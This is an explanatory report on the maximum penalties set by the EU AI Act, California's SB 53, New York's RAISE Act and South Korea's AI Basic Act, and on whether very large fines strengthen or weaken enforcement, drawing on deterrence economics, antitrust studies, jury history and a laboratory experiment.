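# Whether very large maximum penalties strengthen or weaken enforcement of AI safety rules

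## Maximum penalties and the ceilings in AI safety laws

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, South Korea, California and New York enacted laws that bind frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws broadly require developers to assess the serious harm their models could cause, document how they address it, and report serious incidents. The maximum penalties differ enormously. South Korea's is 30 million won, about $20,000. California's is $1 million per violation. The EU's is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion.

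Lawmakers who choose a high maximum penalty generally expect firms to take the rule more seriously, reasoning that a firm weighs the size of a sanction against the chance of incurring it. The opposite worry is that regulators and courts will hesitate to order a very large sanction, and that a firm facing one will contest it for years. Regulators in antitrust, data protection, finance and mine safety have worked with high and low maximums for decades, and their records provide evidence on both views. Interpreting those records requires distinguishing four amounts that public discussion tends to lump together as "the fine".

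### Four different amounts

The maximum penalty, or ceiling, is the largest sanction a statute allows for one violation or one case. The imposed penalty is the sanction a regulator or court orders. The collected penalty is the money paid once appeals are over. The expected penalty is the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size. Of the four, a firm can act only on the expected penalty when it decides whether to comply, and no official record contains it.

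The European Commission's case against the chipmaker Intel shows how far a fine can fall below the legal maximum. In May 2009 the Commission, the EU's main competition enforcer, fined Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep computer makers away from a rival's processors. EU competition law caps such fines at 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission put the fine at 4.15% of Intel's 2008 turnover, which implies a ceiling of roughly €2.55 billion. Intel challenged the fine in court, and in January 2022 the EU's General Court annulled it, so the Commission had to return the money. In September 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of about €376 million for the part of the conduct on which its original findings had survived. In December 2025, more than sixteen years after the first decision, the General Court cut the new fine to about €237 million, which is 22% of the original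 fine and 9% of the ceiling.

Nobody outside Intel knows what penalty its managers expected at the time of the conduct. If they had put the chance of a final fine at one in five, a figure invented for illustration, and had guessed its eventual size correctly, the expected penalty would have been about €47 million, less than 2% of the ceiling. Many firms probably never make such an estimate. But raising the ceiling changes a firm's calculation only if it changes the penalty the firm expects.

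### Two meanings of stronger enforcement

"Strengthening enforcement" can mean that the regulator opens and completes more cases, or that more firms obey the rule. The two can move in opposite directions. If a ceiling of €9 billion frightened every developer into full compliance, the Commission would have no cases to bring. The Commission would also bring none if the ceiling made its own lawyers too cautious to open a file. The number of fines would be zero either way, so it needs to be read alongside a separate measure of how often firms break the rule, such as inspection results or accident figures.

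Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. He recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. He argues that platforms still changed course once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. This is his judgement and he has not measured it, but if he is right, compliance rose even though the Commission had issued no fines.

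The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has signalled a similar start. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use formal powers if these fail. A first year without fines would therefore be weak evidence of whether developers are complying.

### The forms a ceiling takes

The simplest ceiling is a fixed sum, as in South Korea. It needs no accounting, but it matters less to a firm as the firm grows.

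California and New York instead set a maximum penalty per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. California's statute contains no rule for counting. If a developer departs from its own safety procedures in forty tests, the state could plead one violation or forty, for a maximum of $1 million or $40 million. New York also uses a daily rate for one duty, which avoids most disputes over counting because days are easy to count.

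A turnover-based ceiling is a share of the firm's annual worldwide revenue, so it grows with the firm. The EU favours this form, setting the ceiling at 10% in competition law, 6% in the Digital Services Act and 4% in the General Data Protection Regulation. Usually the ceiling is the higher of this percentage and a fixed amount, so a firm with little revenue still faces a substantial maximum penalty.

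Some laws set the maximum fine as a multiple of the gain or the harm. United States federal criminal law, for example, allows a fine of up to twice the gain or twice the loss from an offence. None of the four AI laws does this. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A ceiling of twice the loss at that threshold would be more than $2 billion, over two thousand times the statute's $1 million maximum. But most of the breaches these laws punish are missing documents, late reports and false statements. A late report has no obvious gain or loss to multiply, and a regulator would have to prove one before using the formula.

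### Who imposes the penalty

In the EU the European Commission decides the fine itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Once the Commission has decided, the developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In California the government has to start the lawsuit, because the Attorney General can obtain a penalty only by filing a civil action and persuading a court.

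The European procedure also allows a long gap between the violation and the payment. The Commission has five years after the violation ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect, and that period can also restart or pause.

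### The EU AI Act

For frontier developers the central provision is Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, where the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can use it against a provider that

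- breaks the Act's rules for such models;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, which can extend to restricting or withdrawing a model;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

The rules require every provider to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most advanced ones, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. When setting a penalty, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

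Secondary accounts disagree about the maximum fine for refusing an information request. The statute sets it at 3% of turnover or €15 million, as it does for all four grounds for a fine. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that do not comply with a request or deny access for an evaluation. Those figures probably come from Article 99, where they apply to misleading information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. For Alphabet, the two ceilings differ by about €6 billion. The difference also affects incentives at the point where most investigations begin. Under the statute, a developer that holds an embarrassing safety evaluation faces the same maximum for refusing to hand it over as for the breach it would expose.

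The fining power applies from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Article 99 covers most of the rest of the Act, and it applies to a frontier developer that sells a finished product such as a chatbot. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide, lists its three tiers of maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of listed duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The middle tier includes breaches of the duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content. The higher figure applies to larger firms, but the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page confirms that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized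 enterprises.

Article 99 has applied since August 2025, but the duties it enforces take effect at different times. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. National authorities enforce most of these rules, while the AI Office oversees AI models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This division may be less clear for frontier developers. In May 2026, while the Omnibus was still being negotiated, Christoph wrote that it would give the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

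### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or does not follow its own frontier AI framework. The developer writes that framework to set out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, so it can be penalized for breaking its own rules. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

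A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The Act still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the penalty section does not mention smaller developers, so one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the chapter.

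New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on grounds nearly identical to California's. As in California, the Attorney General sues and a court decides. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

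New York adds a smaller penalty that the state can impose without a lawsuit. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, covering its ownership and contact points, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If the developer fails to file or files false information, then after notice and a hearing the office can levy $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. If the developer does not pay its share, the office can levy a penalty equal to the amount owed.

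### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for frontier models apply if a model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, reflects the state of the art, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. The developer must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the developer must also report safety incidents to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of learning of them. The ministry enforces the Act, and the maximum fine is 30 million won.

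Sources differ on when a firm owes that fine. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that fines come only after a firm ignores a corrective order. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), lists two breaches that carry a fine directly: not telling users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and, for larger foreign companies, not appointing a representative in Korea. Breaches of the frontier safety duties are not on that list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the ministry investigates those breaches and issues a corrective order, and the developer can be fined if it disobeys. A developer that skipped its risk assessment could therefore avoid a fine by complying once ordered to.

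Even the 30 million won fine is mostly theoretical for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases such as loss of life. Ordinary fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

### The same ceilings for a large firm and a small laboratory

The table compares Alphabet with an invented laboratory that is independent of any larger company and has 150 staff, €20 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10^26 threshold. For Alphabet, the table uses a minimum annual revenue of €300 billion, because Christoph's figure implies more than that.

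| Provision | Enforcer | Applies from | Alphabet | Laboratory with €20m revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 101, general-purpose models | Commission (AI Office) | 2 August 2026 | over €9bn | €15m |
| EU Article 99, prohibited practices | mainly national authorities | 2 August 2025 | over €21bn | €1.4m |
| EU Article 99, transparency duties | mainly national authorities | 2 August 2026 | over €9bn | €0.6m |
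| EU Article 99, misleading information | mainly national authorities | 2 August 2025 | over €3bn | €0.2m |
| California SB 53 | Attorney General, through a court | 1 January 2026 | $1m per violation | none |
| New York RAISE Act, safety duties | Attorney General, through a court | 1 January 2027 | $1m, then $3m per violation | none |
| New York RAISE Act, disclosure statement | state office | 1 January 2027 | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid contributions | none |
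| South Korea AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026, with grace period | 30m won | 30m won |

Alphabet earns $1 million in under two minutes and 30 million won in about two seconds. California's Attorney General would have to prove roughly ten thousand separate violations, each penalized at the maximum, to match the fine the Commission could impose in a single decision.

Under Article 101, the laboratory faces a maximum fine of €15 million, three quarters of a year's revenue, because the rule that gives small firms the lower figure applies only to fines under Article 99. Its ceiling for ignoring a letter from the AI Office is therefore more than ten times its ceiling for a practice that the Act bans outright. The percentage-based ceiling exceeds the fixed €15 million only once revenue passes €500 million. The Omnibus added a separate rule for small mid-caps, which *What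 European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (ACT, 2026) describes as companies with under 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. That rule doesn't cover prohibited practices, so when a laboratory outgrows the small-firm category, its ceiling for those practices rises from 7% of its revenue to the full €35 million.

Revenue can also be a poor guide to what a laboratory is able to pay. One that has raised €1 billion and sells almost nothing would lose 1.5% of that money to the largest possible Article 101 fine, and it would owe nothing under either American statute. Ownership also matters, because California includes affiliates' revenue and so treats a small laboratory inside a large group as a large frontier developer. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "provider" and, unlike Article 99, does not use the word "undertaking", which EU competition law applies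 to a whole corporate group. Christoph reaches €9 billion by assuming that Alphabet's entire revenue counts, which a provider facing such a fine would have good reason to dispute.

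## The deterrence argument for very high maximum penalties

The main economic argument for very high penalties is that they raise a firm's expected penalty at little extra cost to the state. A regulator can also raise the expected penalty by catching more violations, but that takes more inspectors, investigators and lawyers.

### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as a choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. By this reasoning, an AI developer skips a safety evaluation when the money and time saved are worth more than the expected penalty. Becker assumes only that offences become rarer when either the probability or the size of the penalty rises, not that offenders calculate precisely.

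His second premise is that detection is costly, because raising the probability of conviction takes more police, judges and juries. His third is that fines are cheap to impose. A fine moves money from the offender to the public and uses almost no resources, whereas a prison needs guards and buildings and keeps the prisoner from working. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) qualifies the third premise by arguing that larger fines cost more to impose because offenders resist them harder, for instance by hiding assets.

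Suppose a firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it responds only to the expected penalty. If the government cuts inspections until the probability of a sanction has halved, and doubles the fine, the expected penalty is unchanged. The firm behaves as before, and the government saves money. It can then repeat the step. Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, the state does best with a probability of sanction close to zero and a fine large enough to preserve deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, conclude from the same reasoning that the best fine takes everything the offender owns, because raising any smaller fine and cutting enforcement would save money. They note that many scholars find this unrealistic and have looked for reasons to set lower fines.

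Under the same model, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of a sanction, so that a violation costs the firm as much as it costs everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping an evaluation adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million. If the state penalizes one in ten skipped evaluations, the fine should be $10 million, ten times the maximum per violation in California's SB 53.

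Polinsky and Shavell think many actual penalties are too low in this sense. In 1995 the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment, so a taxpayer who withheld a dollar would pay back about two cents on average. They also cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations caused, although that figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

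The argument holds only if the probability of a sanction stays the same when the fine goes up. Polinsky and Shavell state this assumption in a footnote and give two reasons it could fail. Juries may convict less readily when penalties are high, and offenders may work harder to avoid detection. Becker had already noted the first problem. If judges or juries balk at a very high penalty, each conviction costs more to obtain, and a moderate fine may work better than an extreme one. With AI developers, the probability could also fall because the regulator hesitates to open a case or the developer wins on appeal.

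### The break-even test

If the probability of a sanction is *p* and the fine is *f*, the expected penalty is *pf*. If the fine becomes *k* times larger and the probability changes to *q*, the expected penalty becomes *qkf*. This is lower than *pf* only if *q* is less than *p*/*k*, which means the probability has fallen by more than a factor of *k*. The table shows what happens when a fine rises from €10 million to €100 million.

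| Fine | Probability of a sanction | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| €10m | 10% | €1m |
| €100m | 10% | €10m |
| €100m | 2% | €2m |
| €100m | 1% | €1m |
| €100m | 0.5% | €0.5m |

If a fine is ten times larger but the probability of being fined drops from 10% to 2%, the expected penalty still doubles. It stays the same if the probability drops to 1%, and halves if the probability drops to 0.5%.

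Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 paper derived the same condition for small changes, that the expected fine keeps rising as long as a 1% increase in the fine lowers the probability by less than 1%. They could not say in general whether the expected fine would rise or fall. They also pointed out that a larger fine might raise the probability, because each offender may be more likely to be detected when there are fewer of them.

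The probability of a sanction can fall more than tenfold through smaller falls at each step of enforcement. The regulator has to discover the violation, open a case, reach a decision and defend it in court. If each step becomes half as likely to succeed, the probability of a sanction falls to a sixteenth of what it was, and even a fine ten times as large leaves the expected penalty lower than before.

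The multiplier in the test is the increase in the fines firms pay, which can be much smaller than the increase in the ceiling. Suppose lawmakers raise a ceiling tenfold, but typical fines only triple, and the larger cases are so much harder to bring that the probability of a fine falls to a quarter of its old level. The expected penalty is then three quarters of what it was. This could happen if a regulator is wary of the high ceiling and rarely imposes the maximum fine.

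### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a laboratory would save €10 million by dropping a safety programme and would face a 5% chance of a sanction. The fine would have to exceed €200 million to deter it. If the laboratory is worth €60 million, its expected loss is at most €3 million, and raising the maximum penalty above €60 million adds no deterrence. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the chance of a sanction above one in six. Legal scholars use the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to deter a firm is larger than the firm could pay.

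Becker accepted this point, writing that fines need support from other punishments, such as prison, when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. For AI developers, the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could play a similar role, since it doesn't depend on how much money the developer has.

Polinsky and Shavell offer another remedy, which is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for harm. In their example, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the state fines the company only after a rupture, the fine has to be $10 million. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters equally well, and a smaller company can pay it. The AI laws already do much of this, because they penalize breaches such as a missing document whether or not anyone has been hurt. But the remedy works only if regulators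 find such breaches more often than they would find the accidents, and a false statement about an internal test may be harder to detect than a disaster.

Ability to pay is less of a constraint for the largest developers, since even the EU's maximum fine is a small share of their annual revenue.

### Penalties that distinguish between violations

If every violation carries the same severe penalty, a firm that has decided to commit a small one has no reason to avoid a large one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence.

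Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same maximum for withholding information as for the breach the information would expose, which could create this problem if the Commission routinely imposed the maximum for both.

A high maximum need not be imposed in every case, and it gives the Commission more room to fine a concealed danger more heavily than a late document. A low maximum can also lead to the same fine for violations of very different severity. If the state penalizes one violation in ten and sets each fine at the harm divided by the probability of a penalty, a maximum of $1 million means that every violation with an expected harm above $100,000 receives the same fine. Polinsky and Shavell similarly conclude that when a regulator's inspections can turn up violations of many sizes, fines should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the worst cases. Marginal deterrence is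 therefore an argument against imposing the maximum routinely, but hardly an argument against having a high one.

### Mistakes and attitudes to risk

Regulators and courts make mistakes, and large penalties make those mistakes more harmful. In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak argue that prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake competitive behaviour for collusion, and that society should therefore not rely on exorbitant penalties that it almost never enforces. Mistakes also weaken deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if courts wrongly clear 20% of the guilty firms they try and wrongly punish 10% of the innocent ones, a given fine deters only 70% as much as it would without errors, because breaking the law raises a firm's expected fine by less.

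When a rule sets a standard of care, firms that fear being fined by mistake may also take more precautions than the standard requires. That may matter for AI developers, since people can honestly disagree about what satisfies a duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks". Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how valuable the models it delays are and how dangerous they might be.

A second reason to set fines below the maximum is that some offenders dislike risk, so a small chance of ruin is worse for them than a certain loss of the same average amount. Kaplow (1989) shows in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that a lower fine with more enforcement can then be better for society. In one of his numerical examples, the best fine is 9.84 when the most an offender could pay is about 11.9. The difference is modest, and Kaplow adds that the concern is unlikely to justify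 fines that are tiny compared with the offender's wealth. His argument therefore does not support a $1 million maximum for a company with revenue in the hundreds of billions.

### Certainty and severity

People with experience of the courts commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker took this view seriously and cited two studies from the 1960s that compared seven serious crimes across American states. In both, crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, but the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect.

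If the same is true of firms, the break-even test overstates how well large fines deter. A 1% chance of losing €100 million and a 10% chance of losing €10 million have the same expected cost, but a firm that responds more to certainty will fear the first less. Becker showed that, in his model, offenders who respond this way like risk. Someone who dislikes risk would fear the rarer, larger fine more.

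There is little reason to assume that a large company has the same attitude to risk as a burglar. But the managers who decide whether the company complies may not have to pay the fine themselves. An executive who expects to leave before a fine arrives may give it little weight, however large it is, and Intel's case shows that a fine can take a long time to become final.

### Evidence from bread and highway contracts

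Price-fixing can be used to test the theory on companies, because prices fall when deterrence works. Block, Nold and Sidak (1980), in *Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, estimated the markup of price over cost for white bread in 20 major American cities between 1965 and 1976. They compared these markups with the US Department of Justice's price-fixing cases against bakers. When the department brought a case in one city, markups also fell in neighbouring cities, which suggests that bakers outside the case took notice.

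They attributed most of this effect to the class actions, lawsuits on behalf of many customers at once, that followed the government's cases. A customer who wins an American antitrust suit can recover three times the overcharge. Criminal fines for price-fixing were small by comparison.

Block, Nold and Sidak's *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1978) models a cartel that collects an overcharge and owes three times that amount in damages if the authorities detect it. On average, the cartel profits as long as the chance of detection is below one in three. If that chance were the same at every price, the cartel would either charge the full monopoly price or not collude at all. Block and colleagues assumed instead that higher prices draw more complaints, so the cartel settles on a markup in between, and heavier penalties or more enforcement lower that markup. The bread results are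 evidence that large penalties can deter companies. But they are weaker evidence for a high maximum that a regulator may or may not use, because the penalty that mattered grew automatically with the gain from the offence, and none of the four AI laws works that way.

In *The Effectiveness of Recent U.S. Government Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Efforts*, Block, Feinstein and Nold studied bid-rigging, in which contractors secretly agree on the prices they will offer for a public project. The Department of Justice had brought three such cases in highway construction before 1975, and it brought nearly 160 over the following years. Late in 1974, Congress also raised the maximum fine for a company from $50,000 to $1 million and the maximum prison term from one year to three. The average fine in highway cases, counting companies and individuals together, rose from about $23,000 in early 1978 to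 more than $230,000 by mid-1982.

They measured collusion by dividing the winning bid on each contract by the state engineer's advance estimate of its cost, then adjusting the ratio for the state and the level of construction activity. Contractors who had been caught told North Carolina officials which projects were rigged, and the adjusted ratio was clearly higher on those projects.

In a national sample of about 3,500 contracts, each additional $100,000 of expected punishment after a conviction was associated with winning bids that were lower by about 7% of the engineer's estimate. The expected punishment combined fines with prison time, valued at $137 a day. After accounting for severity, the study found no detectable effect from a higher probability of facing charges. The probability of conviction mattered only in samples that included the years before 1980, when the measure of it was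 unreliable. The study concluded that the heavier penalties had done more than the larger number of cases, and it advised the government to raise penalties substantially before trying to catch many more offenders.

That advice is close to Becker's, but their own figures don't quite test it. Between January 1980 and March 1982, the expected punishment after a conviction rose almost sixfold, from about $25,000 to $144,000. They estimate that the chance of a colluding contractor facing charges also rose, from under 2% to 37%, and the conviction rate went from 79% to 91%. The larger penalty clearly did not reduce the probability of a sanction, but the department was putting exceptional effort into the industry at the time. Becker recommends heavier penalties with less enforcement, and the data contain no period like that.

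Block and colleagues were cautious about the comparison. Their enforcement measures were the same for every state and mostly rose together over time, so the separate effect of each is hard to identify. Their measure of the chance of facing charges also relied on a rough estimate of how many contractors were colluding. Anything else that pushed bids down across the country in the early 1980s, apart from the changes in construction activity that they allowed for, could be mistaken for an effect of the penalties.

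Congress raised the maximum penalties in late 1974, but Block and colleagues saw no sign that contractors responded until courts began to impose the new penalties in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If AI developers react the same way, the EU's 3% ceiling will have little effect until the Commission has imposed some substantial fines under it.

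## Whether courts and juries convict less when penalties rise

Becker's advice to raise fines and cut enforcement works only if courts go on convicting as readily as before. English juries once became less willing to convict when penalties were severe. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, English law prescribed death for more than 200 crimes, including the theft of goods worth five shillings from a shop. Calkins (1986), in *Summary Judgment, Motions to Dismiss, and Other Examples of Equilibrating Tendencies*, reports the verdicts on 33 people charged with that offence in 1731 and 1732 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Juries convicted one as charged, acquitted twelve, and found the other twenty guilty of stealing goods worth less than five shillings, which spared them the death penalty.

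One man was tried three times for stealing lace. In the first two trials, juries valued the lace at 39 shillings, one shilling below the value at which he would have been hanged. The third theft was from a shop, where the death penalty applied from five shillings. The jury valued that lace at less than five shillings, although the piece was longer than the second.

After Parliament abolished the death penalty for most of these offences, the conviction rate rose from 50% to 80%, according to one historian. A larger police force also brought more prosecutions in those years, so the change in the law may not explain all of the increase.

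### Reasonable doubt and the size of a fine

A similar effect could arise with any penalty, even one far milder than execution, such as a corporate fine. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, considers courts that convict only when they have no reasonable doubt. Jurors who can't be certain of guilt risk punishing an innocent person, and that mistake is worse when the penalty is heavier. They therefore want stronger proof, and they acquit some guilty defendants they would have convicted under a lighter penalty. Lawmakers can't choose the penalty and the probability of conviction separately, because raising the penalty makes conviction less likely.

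Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, put this reasoning into a formula. Suppose that convicting an innocent defendant costs a judge *aF* in regret, where *F* is the fine and *a* measures how much the judge minds that kind of mistake. Acquitting a guilty defendant costs the judge *H*, the harm done by the offence. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least

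*aF* / (*aF* + *H*).

If an offence causes €10 million of harm and *a* is 1 for the judge, a fine of €10 million leads the judge to convict when guilt is at least 50% likely. The threshold rises to 75% with a fine of €30 million and to 90% with a fine of €90 million.

Tripling the fine from €10 million to €30 million lowers the expected penalty only if the government loses more than two thirds of its convictions as a result. That would happen if, in more than two thirds of the cases it used to win, the evidence put the probability of a violation between 50% and 75%. A regulator that brings only strong cases would lose few of them.

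Andreoni mainly argues against imposing the maximum fine for every offence. If a law set the fine at €90 million for every breach, the same judge would want to be 50% certain of guilt for a breach that did €90 million of harm and almost 99% certain for one that did €1 million. Minor offenders would almost never lose in court, and such fines could increase offending. He concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. Stigler's argument about marginal deterrence supports the same conclusion.

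A maximum fine based on turnover rises with the size of the firm, regardless of the harm. Under Article 101, Alphabet faces the same maximum, €9 billion or more, for a late document as for ignoring a dangerous capability. By Andreoni's reasoning, a court that expected a fine near that maximum would want overwhelming proof that the document was late.

But a court responds to the fine it expects to follow a finding of breach, and the AI laws set only maximum penalties. A judge with some doubts can find a breach and order or uphold a small fine. The expected penalty still falls when courts reduce fines in this way, but by less than if they acquitted. Eighteenth-century juries could convict and secure a lighter punishment only by understating the value of stolen goods, such as lace.

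### Courts that dislike severe punishment

Judges may also object to a penalty when they are sure the defendant is guilty. Garoupa's *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* describes courts that would rather acquit, or convict of a lesser offence, than impose a sanction they find excessive. In his example, an offence does 100 of harm and the maximum fine is 2,000. If courts imposed the maximum, a 5% chance of punishment would make the expected fine equal to the harm. If courts refuse to go above 500, the chance has to be 20% to achieve the same.

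Garoupa argues that when courts' reluctance lowers the fine, the government may be better off catching fewer offenders. Detection costs money, and each conviction deters less when the offender pays 500 instead of 2,000. In his example, the best probability of catching an offender could be under 10%, which leaves an expected fine below 50 for an offence that does 100 of harm.

In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the law professor Dan Kahan examined laws against conduct that many people did not yet regard as seriously wrong, such as drunk driving, domestic violence and date rape. He argued that when legislators imposed severe penalties, police became less willing to arrest, prosecutors to charge and juries to convict. Their visible reluctance then confirmed the public's view that the conduct was not so bad. In his account, most officials will enforce a milder law even if they find it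 a little strict, and routine enforcement gradually makes the conduct less acceptable. Lawmakers can then raise the penalty without meeting the same resistance.

Skipping a safety evaluation may be conduct of this kind. Few judges have seen a case about one, and many people in the industry would regard skipping one as a matter of engineering judgement. On Kahan's theory, a legislature should start with modest penalties and increase them as enforcement becomes normal. New York's tenfold cut to the RAISE Act's maximum penalties fits the advice to start low, although lawmakers made it to align the law with California's. The theory works less well for harm that could occur before norms change.

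### Whether graver offences justify weaker proof

Feess and colleagues' formula also supports the main argument on the other side. In the formula, a larger harm *H* lowers the proof that a judge requires, because letting a guilty defendant go becomes a worse mistake. If a legislature raises the fine in proportion to the harm, the effects of the larger fine and the larger harm cancel out, and the standard of proof stays the same. A judge who believed that a developer's conduct had risked a mass-casualty event might convict on weaker evidence than one considering a filing error, even with a far larger fine at stake.

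The economist Steven Landsburg goes further in *How to Be Reasonable*, a post on his blog The Big Questions. In his simple model, the standard of proof that best serves the public is laxer when the punishment is harsher. A strong penalty may deter enough crime to make up for some wrongful convictions, while a weak one deters too little to justify any.

In his model, each crime leaves a fixed number of suspects who all look equally guilty, and the courts either convict all of them or none. Suppose there are two suspects per crime, and offenders' gains are spread evenly between zero and the victim's loss. Convicting both suspects is better for society than convicting neither if the punishment is more than two thirds of the victim's loss. With five suspects per crime, the punishment has to exceed about 89% of the loss for convicting all of them to be better.

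Landsburg calls the model too simple to give useful cutoffs. It treats punishment as a pure cost to society, like prison. One reader pointed out that fines only move money, so applying the model to them would mean convicting everybody, however weak the evidence. Other readers objected that people stop respecting and helping a legal system that knowingly punishes the innocent. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, counts false convictions among the costs of crime and lets courts spend more effort on avoiding them. In his model, the best penalty and the best level of care both rise with the harm, sometimes in sudden jumps. Landsburg and Rasmusen both describe what courts ought to do. Whether real decision-makers become stricter about proof as penalties rise is an empirical question.

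### A laboratory test

Feess and colleagues tested the theory on 144 people, nearly all students, at the University of Bonn in June 2015. They paired potential violators with judges, without using those words with the participants. The violator could take 2,400 points, worth €4.80, that were set aside for a children's charity. In two of each person's four decisions, money that the violator left alone still had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident. The judge saw only whether the money was gone. If it was, the judge could impose a fine of 1,200 points in some decisions and 3,600 in others. Judges earned the same whatever they decided, and the fines went to the charity.

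The table shows what people chose when the money could disappear by accident. The last row is the fine multiplied by the share of judges who punished.

| | Fine of 1,200 points | Fine of 3,600 points |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who punished | 58% | 31% |
| Violators who took the money | 78% | 44% |
| Expected fine for taking it | 700 points | about 1,100 points |

When the fine was three times as large, judges punished just over half as often as under the smaller fine. The expected fine was still higher, and violators took the money much less often.

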